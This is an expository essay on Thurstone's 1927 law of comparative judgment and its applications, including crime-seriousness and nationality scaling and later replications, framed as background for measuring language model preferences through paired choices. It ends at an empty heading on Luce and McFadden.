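# Thurstone's Law of Comparative Judgment and Discrete Choice Experiments as Precedents for Eliciting Language Model Preferences

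## Measuring preference by asking for choices

Paired comparison measures how much people value things by asking them to choose between two at a time. A respondent reads two job offers, or looks at two samples of handwriting, and picks one. A researcher uses many such answers to calculate a number for each item, so that the gap between two items' numbers predicts how often respondents pick one over the other. Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published a general theory of the method in 1927, and economists later built surveys on the same idea to estimate what people would pay for a shorter commute or a cleaner river. In the 2020s, researchers began asking language models, the programs behind chatbots, to make such choices and fitting the same equations to the answers.

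A forced choice is a question that offers two or more options and requires the respondent to pick one. The number estimated for each option from these choices is its scale value, or fitted utility.

Numerical ratings are hard to interpret, although asking for them is simpler than asking for choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of people who rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. There is no obvious reason why the step from 5 to 6 should be the same size as the step from 6 to 7. Two people who agree equally strongly may also give different ratings, such as 6 and 4. To make a choice, a respondent doesn't need a unit and only has to judge which option has more of the quality being measured.

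Thurstone used forced choices in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. He gave 239 undergraduates a list of paired nationalities, asked which they would rather associate with, and told anyone who could not decide to "simply underline one of them anyway". He reasoned that two nationalities the group liked about equally would get about the same number of underlinings. Indifference then appears as a share near one half. If respondents may answer "equal", each has to decide how small a difference to ignore, and they will not all use the same threshold.

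Those shares can show how far apart two options are, as well as which one is preferred. Suppose that 90 per cent of answers favour A over B, and 55 per cent favour C over D. The first pair is plainly further apart, but measuring how much further requires an assumption about why the answers vary. One such assumption is that each option makes a slightly different impression every time, and that these impressions follow a bell curve around a usual value, with the same spread for every option. A share of 90 per cent then corresponds to a gap of about 1.28 standard deviations of the difference between two impressions, and a share of 55 per cent to a gap of about 0.13, so the first gap is about ten times the second. A share of 100 per cent gives only the order, because any large enough gap would produce it, so the method needs some inconsistency in the answers to measure distance.

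### The psychophysical background

Thurstone took this reasoning from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest difference in weight a person can detect, called the just noticeable difference, is roughly a constant fraction of the weight, so someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 can just tell 210 from 200. In 1860, Gustav Fechner assumed that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation and derived a law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Nearly a century of argument followed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The physicist Norman Campbell objected that nobody can lay two sensations end to end like two rods, so psychologists had shown only how to put sensations in order.

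Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* points out that "just noticeable" is ambiguous until someone specifies how often the observer must notice the difference. The usual convention was 75 per cent of trials. Psychologists needed a convention because an observer who compares the same two weights on successive occasions does not always give the same answer. Earlier workers had mostly treated this inconsistency as error around a threshold. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* makes it central. Whatever process occurs in an observer who looks at a specimen, it fluctuates, and the size of the fluctuation is itself something to measure.

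Once the fluctuation can differ from one stimulus to the next, Fechner's equal steps are in doubt. Thurstone illustrated this with an invented series of six stimuli, each 10 per cent larger than the one before. The gaps between neighbours on the psychological scale are 21, 25, 31, 38 and 44, but the fluctuation also grows along the series, so observers tell each neighbouring pair apart 75 per cent of the time. Differences that people notice equally often can therefore be assumed equal only if the fluctuation is constant, and Thurstone wanted researchers to test for this before they built a scale on that assumption.

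Weber's and Fechner's laws both require a physical measurement of the stimulus. Thurstone's law, which relates the share of choices to distances on the scale, does not. As Thurstone observed in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, it therefore needs no correct answer, only the share of judgments that agree. This matters most for measuring preference. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled that he came to the idea while teaching. Lifted weights were dull, so he asked his students which of two nationalities they would rather have their sister marry, or which of two offences was more serious, even though the seriousness of an offence cannot be measured physically.

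### Scale values, noise and the missing zero

This approach assumes what economists later named a random utility model. Each option's value varies from moment to moment around a usual level, which is its scale value. A respondent comparing two options picks the one with the higher value at that moment, so they will sometimes pick the option that is usually worse. The share of choices each option receives depends on how far apart the two scale values are, relative to how much the momentary values vary.

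Thurstone framed his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He also allowed asking several hundred people to judge each pair once, which is far more practical but requires an extra assumption about how opinions are distributed across the group. The "noise" is then largely disagreement between people who may each be quite sure of their answer.

The prediction depends only on the differences between scale values, which limits what one can do with the numbers. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gave scales of this type their standard name, interval scales. On an interval scale, equal numerical differences represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero and the unit are conventions. Stevens's example is temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It makes no sense to call 60 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 30, since the same two temperatures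 are 140 and 86 in Fahrenheit, which have a different ratio. Ratios of differences do stay the same after conversion. If three options have scale values of 0, 1 and 3, a researcher could just as well report 10, 12 and 16. The second gap is twice the first in both versions, but the third option is worth three times the second only in the original version.

A scale made from pairwise choices alone has no natural zero, so it cannot show whether people like the option they choose or only dislike it less than the alternative. In the nationality study, Thurstone set "American" at zero because his students chose it most often. Every other nationality then had a negative value, but this is not evidence that the students disliked any of them. Fixing a zero point between liking and disliking requires other evidence, and late in his career Thurstone was running an experiment for that purpose.

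The unit of the scale is also a convention, based on the noise in the observer's judgments. Thurstone thought that practice in comparing two lights makes an observer's impressions more consistent without changing how bright each light usually looks. The share of trials in which the observer judges a given light brighter then moves further from one half. Someone who saw only those shares and used the noise as the unit would conclude that the lights had come to look more different in brightness.

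Thurstone's students reported whom they would rather associate with, but nobody observed whom they actually associated with. Economists use the term "stated preferences" for preferences taken from answers to questions, which are often about hypothetical cases. They infer "revealed preferences" from what people do when something is at stake, such as buying one product instead of another. Stated preferences are useful because researchers can collect them even for things that no shop sells, but respondents lose nothing by giving a wrong or careless answer. The distinction also applies to language models, because the option a model names in reply to a hypothetical question is a different sort of evidence from what it does in the middle of a task, when it can act on that option.

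### How a language model answers a choice question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose a prompt describes two options, labels them A and B, and asks for a single letter. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, a hundred runs will produce about ninety As.

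Whoever runs the model can make this draw more or less variable by changing the sampling temperature. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the odds in the example stay at 9 to 1. At 0.5 they become 81 to 1, and A comes up about 99 per cent of the time. At 2 they fall to 3 to 1, and A comes up 75 per cent of the time. At 0, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token. An experimenter can therefore change the share of choices, and with it any utilities fitted to sampled answers, without changing the model, whereas no such setting exists for human subjects.

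Each call to a model also normally starts from a fresh context, with nothing carried over from earlier calls unless someone includes it. People remember their earlier answers, so when Thurstone repeated 21 of his pairs to see how far the shares would shift, he scattered the repeats through the list to give students little chance to recall their first answers. An experimenter can ask a language model the identical question a thousand times without that precaution, but the answers are a thousand draws from essentially one set of probabilities. It is not obvious that they resemble either the answers of a thousand people or those of one person on a thousand occasions.

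The method of measuring the share also depends on whether the model answers immediately. If it does, the probabilities it assigns to the letters A and B give the share, and a researcher with access to them can read it off without sampling. Many current models instead write out long reasoning before the final answer. A random draw early in the reasoning may lead one run to discuss salary and another to discuss commuting time, and by the end of each run the probability of A, given that reasoning, may be close to 0 or 1. Because the variation is then in the reasoning, the researcher has to run the whole process repeatedly to estimate the share. A share of 70 per cent estimated this way may measure something very different from a share of 70 per cent read from the probabilities of an immediate answer.

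### What must be true of the respondent

Fitting Thurstone's model can produce scale values even when the model does not describe the choices. Suppose respondents pick A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent of the time, and C over A 70 per cent of the time. Three points on a line cannot produce this pattern. A least-squares fit of the simplest form of the model will still return three scale values, but they will all be equal and predict a share of 50 per cent for every pair, which is 20 percentage points below each observed share.

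Thurstone knew this and wanted a check. In *The Measurement of Value*, he imagined erasing some of the shares from the table and held that a good theory should be able to reconstruct them. Similarly, *A Mental Unit of Measurement* treats the bell curve as a hypothesis to test and, if it fails, replace with another form.

Researchers disagree about how much such a check establishes. Stevens counted any assignment of numerals to things by a consistent rule as measurement, so even the circular example qualifies, though not as useful measurement. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, thought this definition had done real damage. He argued that whether an attribute has a quantitative structure is an empirical hypothesis that may be false, and that a scientist has to test it before devising a procedure to put numbers on the attribute. He found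 that 39 of the 44 psychology books he examined defined measurement the way Stevens did. Thurstone's reconstruction test partly meets Michell's demand, since a table of shares can fail it. Passing it is evidence that the choices behave as if the options lay on one line, though other structures might also pass.

The usual interpretation of the fitted numbers depends on several assumptions about the respondent. The options must have fairly settled values that don't change with the alternatives offered. The noise must have roughly the assumed form and stay the same throughout the experiment. The choices must also reflect what the researcher wants to measure, which good fit can't establish. A respondent might ignore the content of the options and tend to pick the longer description, with some random slips when the lengths are close. The answers could fit Thurstone's model very well and allow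 anyone to reconstruct the missing shares, but the resulting scale would measure length. Researchers can usually rule this out with a person by talking to them or by knowing what people are like, but with a language model they have to do so by experiment. They also have to test whether the scale describes the people whose writing the model learned from.

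## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, 1927

The law of comparative judgment is an equation that converts how often observers choose one item over another into a distance between the two. Thurstone meant it for handwriting specimens, children's drawings, grey papers and anything else an observer can compare by saying that one has "more" of some quality. The researcher has to name the quality first, because the same handwriting specimens will rank differently for general excellence than for letter size.

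### From momentary impressions to an equation

Thurstone called the observer's fluctuating impression of a specimen the discriminal process. He chose a noncommittal name because the law doesn't depend on whether the process is mental, chemical or electrical. The process that a specimen produces most often is its modal discriminal process, whose position on the scale is the specimen's scale value, S. The standard deviation of the impressions around S is the discriminal dispersion, σ. Ambiguous specimens have large dispersions. Thurstone's examples were a beautiful but unusual handwriting, or one in German script, which might set off prejudices that have little to do with the writing.

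Suppose the observer now compares specimens 1 and 2. The observer chooses whichever makes the higher impression at that moment, so the choice depends only on the difference between the two impressions. Over many occasions these differences form a distribution with a mean of S₁ − S₂. Its variance is the sum of the two impressions' variances minus twice their covariance, or σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two impressions' deviations from their usual values in the same judgment.

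If the impressions follow bell curves, their differences do too. The share of judgments in favour of specimen 1 is the part of that curve above zero, and it depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero. Thurstone wrote this number as x₁₂ and looked it up in a table of the normal distribution. It is 0 for a share of 50 per cent and 0.674 for 75 per cent, and it is negative for any share below one half. The distance between the specimens must then be x₁₂ times the standard deviation of the differences, which is the law:

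S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Only x₁₂ comes directly from the data. The researcher has to estimate or assume everything under the square root. The derivation also assumes that the observer acts on any difference between the two impressions, however tiny. Thurstone doubted that this was quite true but expected the error to be small. In a retrospective introduction, he called *Psychophysical Analysis*, the paper in which he derived the equation, his best contribution to psychology.

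### What the correlation does to the distance

Suppose an observer picks A over B 75 per cent of the time, and both items have a dispersion of 1. If the two impressions vary independently, r is 0, the square root is √2, and the distance is 0.95. If r is 0.5, the square root is 1 and the distance is 0.67. If r is −0.5, the square root is √3 and the distance is 1.17. A share of 75 per cent fits all three distances, and asking more people about the same pair won't show which is correct.

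This is because a deviation common to both items cancels out. If both impressions rise together, the observer rarely reverses the judgment, so items that still produce a reversal one time in four must be close. If one impression tends to rise when the other falls, reversals are more common, and the items must be further apart for A to win 75 per cent of the time.

Thurstone gave two reasons why r might not be zero. An observer in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both handwriting specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an observer who finds one specimen unusually fine tends to see the other as a little worse than they otherwise would. Thurstone believed that contrast was strong for simple stimuli such as lifted weights and grey papers, and slight for complicated ones such as handwriting, especially when the two items are close in quality. He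 therefore thought it safe to set r at zero for handwriting and drawings, although he said that experiments had yet to confirm the pattern.

The value of r matters less than whether it is the same for every pair. If all dispersions equal σ, the square root becomes σ√(2(1 − r)). A single r then multiplies every distance by the same factor, which changes only the unit, and the unit is arbitrary. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, pointed out that the simplest form of the law therefore requires the correlations to be equal but not necessarily zero. He could easily imagine attitude questions with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but found it hard to imagine a set whose correlations were all zero.

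Assuming the same r for every pair distorts the estimated gaps when r actually differs between pairs. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time with r at 0.5, and B beats C 75 per cent of the time with r at −0.5, the true gaps are 0.67 and 1.17, but a researcher who assumes one r will report them as equal. A and B could easily have the higher r if they resemble each other, so that whatever raises an observer's opinion of one also raises their opinion of the other.

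### Counting the unknowns, and the five cases

A researcher who compares every item with every other gets one equation per pair, so n items give n(n − 1)/2 equations. Each item has an unknown scale value and an unknown dispersion, which makes 2n unknowns, not counting the correlations. Setting one item's scale value to 0 and its dispersion to 1 removes two of them. If each pair also had its own correlation, every equation would add an unknown and the problem could not be solved. Thurstone therefore assumed one r for the whole set, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. The method needs at least five items, because four give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten equations for nine.

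Having enough equations is necessary but doesn't guarantee an answer. If five items have equal dispersions, r affects only the unit, and the ten equations can't determine it however precise the shares are. More generally, adding the same random amount to every impression, as a passing mood might, changes the dispersions and correlations without changing any choice. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, studied the version that lets every correlation vary. They found constraints under which researchers can estimate the correlations, but other constraints would work as well. Tsai, in *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*, likewise examined families of Thurstone models that are equivalent for the same kind of data. A fitted correlation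 therefore depends partly on the constraints the researcher chose.

Thurstone set out five cases of the law, each simplifying it further or extending its use. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of items that yields at least as many equations as unknowns.

| Case | Who judges | Correlation r | Dispersions | Fewest items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One observer, each pair many times | The same for all pairs | May differ | 5 |
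| II | A group, each person judging each pair once | The same for all pairs | May differ | 5 |
| III | Either | Zero | May differ | 4 |
| IV | Either | Zero | Differ only moderately | 4 |
| V | Either | Zero | Equal | 2 |

In Case III the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The square root made this laborious to solve by hand for a long list of items, so Case IV replaces it with 0.707(σ₁ + σ₂). The approximation is close if the larger dispersion is no more than about 1.5 times the smaller. For dispersions of 1 and 1.5, the exact value is 1.80 and the approximation gives 1.77. Case V assumes that all dispersions are equal and uses their common value as the unit, so S₁ − S₂ = 1.414x₁₂.

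Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful and recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". Case V nonetheless became the most popular form, according to *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011). Before Thurstone, the educational psychologist Edward Thorndike had scaled handwriting in a way equivalent to Case V, without giving a theory for it.

Case V's simplicity makes it easy to test. Three items give three equations with two unknowns, so two of the shares predict the third. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, A should beat C about 91 per cent of the time. An observed share of 75 or 99 per cent would count against Case V. Case III has four unknowns for the same three items and could often fit either result by adjusting the dispersions.

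In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone described how unequal dispersions mislead. Two specimens, B and C, are equally good on average and both are better than A, but observers find C much harder to judge. Suppose A is at 0 and B and C are at 2, with dispersions of 1 for A and B and 3 for C. B then beats A 92 per cent of the time, C beats A only 74 per cent of the time, and B and C split their comparisons evenly. A researcher who applies Case V to each pair will calculate that B is 2.0 above A, that C is 0.9 above A, and that B and C are level. These three results cannot all hold on one scale. The usual least-squares fit compromises by placing B about 1.6 and C about 1.3 above A, so C ranks below B only because observers find it harder to judge.

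In a second paper of the same series, Mosteller (1951) showed that when one item has an unusual dispersion, Case V misplaces that item but leaves the others properly spaced. The error is therefore less of a problem for a researcher with one such item in a long list, unless that item is the one of interest.

A researcher can also check the assumptions directly by taking two items, A and B, and plotting the x-values of all the other items against A on one axis and against B on the other. Thurstone showed that the points should fall on a straight line if the impressions are normal, and that the line should have a slope of 1 if the dispersions are equal. The slopes weren't 1 when he applied this check to the preferences of 250 high school students among thirteen nationalities, so he also fitted Case III in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. The average error in the predicted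 shares fell from 3.6 percentage points under Case V to 2.5. Some improvement would be expected anyway, because Case III estimates twelve more numbers from the same 78 shares, and Thurstone warned that the individual dispersions probably had large errors.

### One observer and a group

Thurstone wrote that the law applies fundamentally to a single observer. Case II extends it to a group with the same algebra, but the bell curve has a different status there.

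Thurstone denied assuming that a single observer's impressions are normally distributed. No scale of excellence exists before the experiment, and the researcher constructs one by spacing the items so that the observer's impressions form a bell curve. A researcher who is free to stretch the scale can make the impressions of any one item normal, but the same stretching has to work for all the other items too, and it may not. Thurstone tested this by calculating the distance between two items from their comparisons with a third item, then with a fourth, and checking whether the answers agreed. He reported that a rectangular distribution of impressions would produce gross discrepancies between the predicted and observed shares.

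Applying the law to a group involves assuming that the opinions of several hundred people are normally distributed on a scale defined by one observer's fluctuations, which may or may not be true. Thurstone thought it probably was true for the apparent weight of a cylinder. He was less certain about handwriting, and considered the assumption safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

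If 60 per cent of a group are certain that A is far better than B, and the other 40 per cent are certain that it is far worse, A wins 60 per cent of the choices and Case V places the items 0.36 apart. Case V would give the same distance if everyone found A and B nearly indistinguishable and guessed with a slight lean towards A. The 60 per cent share alone can't distinguish the two groups, but asking everyone again would, because the divided group would repeat its answers while many people in the undecided group would change theirs.

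The other symbols in the equation also change meaning when the law is applied to a group. σ then largely measures how much people disagree about an item, and r measures whether those who like one item more than average also tend to like the other. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone applied the law to 266 students' judgments of crimes and admitted that the step from one observer to many was "a weak point in the argument". He defended it by pointing out that the fitted scale reproduced the observed shares fairly well. That is reasonable evidence for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one student's judgments would fit the same scale.

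The issue still affects anyone who uses the method. R Documentation's *thurstone*, the manual page for a program that fits Case V, describes data from one subject who repeats the comparisons or from subjects who "act as random replicates of each other". Anyone who pools answers from several language models has to check whether that group is split.

### Why shares near 0 and 1 are poor evidence of distance

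The normal curve is thin in its tails, so at the extremes a small change in the share means a large change in x. If one more of 200 judgments of a pair goes to A, the share rises by half a percentage point. This moves x by about 0.01 from 55 per cent, but by 0.25 from 99 per cent. Shares near 99 per cent vary less from sample to sample, which offsets part of the problem, but with 200 judgments the standard error of x is still about 0.26 at 99 per cent, compared with 0.09 at 55 per cent.

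Thurstone proposed weighting each equation accordingly. For an equal number of judgments per pair, the weight is Z²/(pq), where p is the share, q is 1 − p, and Z is the height of the standard normal curve at x. The weight is 0.63 at a share of 55 per cent and 0.07 at 99 per cent, so the first equation should count nearly nine times as much as the second. The assumed shape of the curve also matters most at extreme shares. At 99 per cent, x is 2.33 on the normal curve but 2.53 on a logistic curve with the same standard deviation, which has fatter tails.

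A unanimous pair is worse still, because x is then infinite. Thurstone found the weights too awkward to calculate with and dropped every share above 97 or below 3 per cent. Tsukida and Gupta object that this discards the information that people strongly prefer one item. A common alternative is to give the losing item half a vote. Unanimity among 100 judges then becomes a share of 99.5 per cent, and x is 2.58. With 1,000 unanimous judges x is 3.29, so the distance is more than a quarter larger only because the researcher asked more people.

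Tsukida and Gupta prefer maximum likelihood, which chooses the scale values that make the whole table of choices most probable and does not require converting a share of 100 per cent into a distance. An item that beats some rivals every time gets a finite value as long as it sometimes loses to others. If it wins every comparison, it has no finite best value, because raising its value always makes the observed choices more probable. Tsukida and Gupta also describe a version that assumes beforehand that scale values follow a bell-shaped distribution. This keeps the winning item's value finite, but its distance above the others then depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

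## Scaling the seriousness of crimes and the liking of nationalities, 1927 to 1931

Between 1927 and 1931 Thurstone applied his law to people's judgments of which crimes are more serious and which nationalities they would rather associate with. He wanted to know whether answers full of prejudice and strong feeling would still fit on a scale, so he built several checks into his questionnaires.

### Nineteen offences

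For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone paired 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible ways. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each pair. A student who found two offences equally serious still had to underline one, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". Some students in a preliminary trial hadn't known all the terms, so everyone in the main study received a sheet of brief definitions. At most five students left any one pair blank.

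To build the scale, Thurstone assumed that all the offences had equal dispersions, as in Case V. This let him convert the percentages into distances, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions. For example, 75.4 per cent of the students thought forgery more serious than bootlegging, which puts forgery 0.69 above bootlegging. He averaged such distances over the whole list to find each offence's position, and set vagrancy, the least serious, at zero.

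He then estimated a separate dispersion for each offence to calculate the share of students who should judge one offence more serious than another. Seduction, then a crime in many American states, had a scale value of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438. Forgery had a scale value of 1.562 and a dispersion of 0.613. The gap between the scale values is 0.711, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.438² + 0.613²), or 0.753. Dividing the gap by this standard deviation gives 0.94, which corresponds to a predicted share of 83 per cent. In the data, 82 per cent of the students judged seduction more serious.

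This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Thurstone had used the 82 per cent, along with all the other shares, to calculate the scale values and dispersions. The agreement also depends on using separate dispersions. With the equal dispersions he had assumed when he built the scale, the same gap gives a share of only 76 per cent.

The predictions for other pairs were less accurate, with some off by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9. Thurstone thought this was as close a fit as he could expect from 266 students, and he was roughly right. The standard error of a share near one half is about 3 points for a group of that size, so chance would produce a handful of 6-point misses among 171 pairs, but very few 9-point misses.

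At the top of the scale, rape has a higher value than homicide, although 56 per cent of students judged homicide more serious when they compared the two directly. Rape has the higher value because larger majorities, on average, judged it more serious than the other crimes on the list. Thurstone suggested that the data might be unreliable. That is possible, but a split as uneven as 56 to 44 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty if opinion had been evenly divided. Unequal dispersions could also explain the disagreement, because the equal-dispersion calculation would place homicide too low if opinions about it varied more than opinions about rape.

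Thurstone answered the "weak point" in his argument, the step from one observer to a group, by pointing to the overall fit. But no student saw the same pair twice, so the study gives no information about how consistent any one student was.

### Twenty-one nationalities

The nationality study, published in 1928, did repeat some questions. Thurstone used 21 nationalities and other groups, which make 210 pairs, and repeated 21 of the pairs so that each group appeared in two of them. He meant the study as a severe test of his law, and deliberately did not make his group of 239 undergraduates more uniform. About 15 per cent were Jewish, 10 per cent Catholic and 64 per cent Protestant, and at least 40 per cent of their parents and grandparents were born abroad. He doubted that such a mixed group's opinions of each nationality would follow the bell curve that Case V requires.

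The shares calculated from the fitted scale differed from the observed shares by 3.0 percentage points on average. For the repeated pairs, the observed shares differed by 1.9 points between the first and second appearance. Thurstone concluded that the law fitted surprisingly well, since instability in the answers themselves accounted for part of the misfit. However, the same students answered both times, so the 1.9 points reflect how much their answers changed, not how much another group's answers would have differed.

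The misfit was much larger in the 20 pairs that included "Jew", where it averaged 6 points. Thurstone thought that opinion of Jews might have two peaks, because 15 per cent of the students were Jewish and prejudice against Jews was common among the rest. Alternatively, opinion might have a single peak but an unusually wide spread, and Case V allows for neither pattern.

A two-peaked distribution can keep an option's share from falling as low as Case V predicts. If 15 per cent of a group prefer one option to all others, and everyone else dislikes it, its share will never fall below 15 per cent, however popular its rival is. Case V predicts a share of 8 per cent against a rival two dispersions higher on the scale, and 2 per cent against a rival three dispersions higher. No single scale value can fit both the pairs that the option narrowly loses and the pairs that it should lose almost unanimously.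 A wide spread also pulls shares towards one half. Separate tables for Jewish students and for everyone else would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but Thurstone left both as conjectures.

He also proposed measuring tolerance by the length of the scale. His students' scale values covered a range of nearly six dispersions. He argued that a group whose values covered only three would be more tolerant of national differences, because its shares would be closer to one half. But shares near one half can also come from a group split between opposite prejudices, or from careless answers, a possibility that users of conjoint analysis later faced.

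### Before and after a film

A useful scale of attitudes should change when the attitudes do. Thurstone tested this in *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes* (1931) by giving 240 schoolchildren in Mendota, Illinois, a questionnaire that listed 13 kinds of offender, including beggars, bootleggers and bank robbers, in all 78 possible pairs. The children underlined the one in each pair who they thought should be punished more severely. A week later they saw *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler, with free tickets, and they filled in the same questionnaire again the next morning.

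"Gambler" moved sharply towards the serious end of the scale, while the other 12 offenders hardly moved. Thurstone had chosen the film because he thought its interesting main character might make the children more lenient, but the change was in the opposite direction. He noted that the children's idea of gambling may have changed along with their attitude to it, since many had probably known little about gambling for high stakes. The scale value can't distinguish a harsher view of the same activity from a new understanding of the word.

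John M. Linacre reanalysed the published shares with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores. His note, *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF* (Thurstone and Linacre, 2002), confirms that the shift in "gambler" was much too large to be chance. It also reports that "gangster" and "beggar" fitted the model poorly before the film but not after.

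Thurstone repeated the experiment in Princeton, Illinois, where 254 children saw *Hide Out*, a film that involved bootlegging. This time no item's position on the scale changed noticeably, including that of "bootlegger". The children also marked which of 28 statements about prohibition they agreed with, and those scores didn't change significantly either. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called paired comparison "far more sensitive" than statement scales of this sort, but here neither method showed a clear change.

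Neither town had a group that filled in the questionnaire twice without seeing a film, and Thurstone admitted that some children might have connected the free tickets with the questions. But the result in Princeton makes it less likely that repetition alone changed the scale value of "gambler" in Mendota.

The second Mendota scale was also slightly shorter, with a spread 0.95 times that of the first. Thurstone attributed this to boredom. Children who are tired of a questionnaire underline more carelessly, which adds noise without changing their opinions. Because the noise is the unit of the scale, the offences then appear closer together. He corrected for this by stretching the second scale to match the first, assuming that the true values had stayed the same on average. This is hard to reconcile with his 1928 proposal that a narrow scale could indicate tolerance, because a table of shares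 alone can't distinguish tolerance from boredom.

### Repeating the crime study

In 1927 the students had placed all four sex offences above every property offence. Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, rescaled the seriousness of crimes with a comparable group of American students. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, reports that Coombs found much the same order overall, but that homicide had replaced rape at the top and students judged the other sex offences less serious than before, relative to crimes against people and property. Replications in the 1970s found that sex offences had fallen further, although rape stayed in second place.

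For *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (2000), Stone gave Thurstone's original pairs and definitions to 260 students in 1998. They ranked homicide most serious and vagrancy least serious, as students had in 1927. The only clear outlier was bootlegging, which the earlier students had judged during Prohibition. Stone called the similarity between the two scales remarkable, but the correlation was only 0.51, so the two sets of scale values share about a quarter of their variation. A scale should change over 70 years if attitudes do, so a low correlation isn't a failure of the method. It does mean that the 1927 values describe the attitudes of the students of that time better than they describe the crimes themselves.

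Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, looked more closely at individual respondents. He asked 80 students to compare every pair among 10 offences, choosing the more serious one and estimating how much more serious it was. The estimates agreed closely with the share of students who chose each offence in a pair. The pooled data fitted Thurstone's model very well, and the resulting scale was similar to both Thurstone's and Coombs's.

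When Borg analysed the students individually, he found that 69 per cent of the average data combined answers from distinct subgroups, whose members divided the offences into sets and could not compare seriousness between sets. For example, a student might have a clear order for violent offences and another for frauds, but no settled view of how a fraud compares with an assault. A forced choice makes that student answer anyway. Averaging over students who divide the offences differently can produce a smooth scale that many of them don't share. Borg concluded that the scales of Thurstone and Coombs describe a regularity of the population.

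This limits what Thurstone could claim from a good fit. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, he held that items lie on a single dimension if the distances between them add up correctly for every pair, within measurement error. Borg's pooled data fitted excellently, but the single dimension may describe only the group's averages. Divisions within a group sometimes produce a poor fit, as in the nationality study, but Borg's students show that they don't always.

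### What a good fit proves

Even random answers can fit Thurstone's model. Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the documentation for a program by the psychologist William Revelle, demonstrates this with 100 random rankings of five items. The program converts the rankings into choices between pairs, fits Case V and calculates a standard index of fit, which is nearly perfect.

The index is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared observed shares. With 100 random rankings, each share is typically within about 5 percentage points of one half. A model that gives all five items the same scale value predicts one half for every pair, so a typical squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. The squared shares are about 0.25, so the index is about 0.99 before the program adjusts any scale values.

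A high index is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In the Personality Project's *A Theory of Data*, Revelle fitted Case V to real choices between nine vegetables and obtained an index of 0.994. Predicting 50 per cent for every pair would still have given an index of 0.81. The scale is a real improvement on that, but 0.994 by itself could equally have come from random data. Revelle also tried a different rule, which predicts an item's chance of winning by dividing its value by the sum of both items' values. Under that rule, scales with very different values fitted the choices almost equally well.

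Thurstone instead reported the average error in percentage points, which is easier to interpret but has a similar weakness. If his 239 students had underlined nationalities at random, a scale with every value equal would have missed the observed shares by about 2.6 points on average, less than the 3.0 points he reported as evidence for his law. His low error counts as evidence only because the observed shares varied so widely, with some above 97 per cent. Random underlining would also have made the two shares for a repeated pair differ by about 3.6 points on average, almost twice the difference he found.

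The four checks in Thurstone's studies cover different problems, and a respondent could pass one while failing another.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot of the wording | Respondents who don't know a term | Respondents who know the term but picture different cases |
| Count of omissions | Pairs that many respondents won't judge | Guesses made only because the instructions require an answer |
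| Repeated pairs | Answers that change within a session | Consistent habits, such as always underlining the first name |
| Predicted against observed shares | Options that don't fit on one line with the rest | Random answers, and subgroups whose differences average out |

Later researchers added other precautions. Gorsuch (1938), in *A Scale of Seriousness of Crimes*, sent 120 pairs of crimes to 158 people, including psychologists, police and judges. He reversed the order of the pairs on half of the questionnaires so that tiredness would not always affect the same pairs. He also published a measure of disagreement for each crime, which let readers see which positions on the scale were in dispute. The measure was nearly four times as large for sodomy as for burglary.

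Only 80 people returned Gorsuch's questionnaire. Another 13 wrote to explain why they couldn't answer, and many objected to comparing crimes without knowing the circumstances. Gorsuch replied that people who judge criminal records seldom have more information than that. But the objection raises a problem for the scale, because people who do answer may be imagining different circumstances.

Trynes later examined this. In a first experiment, 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compared crimes from one-word descriptions. In a second, 51 people read descriptions of one or two sentences. Each crime had a mild and a severe version, which differed in the financial or physical harm to the victim. The crimes' positions on the scale shifted systematically with the amount of harm, so the respondents paid attention to the descriptions and not only to the names of the crimes.

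## From Luce's choice axiom to McFadden's logit model, 1952 to 1974

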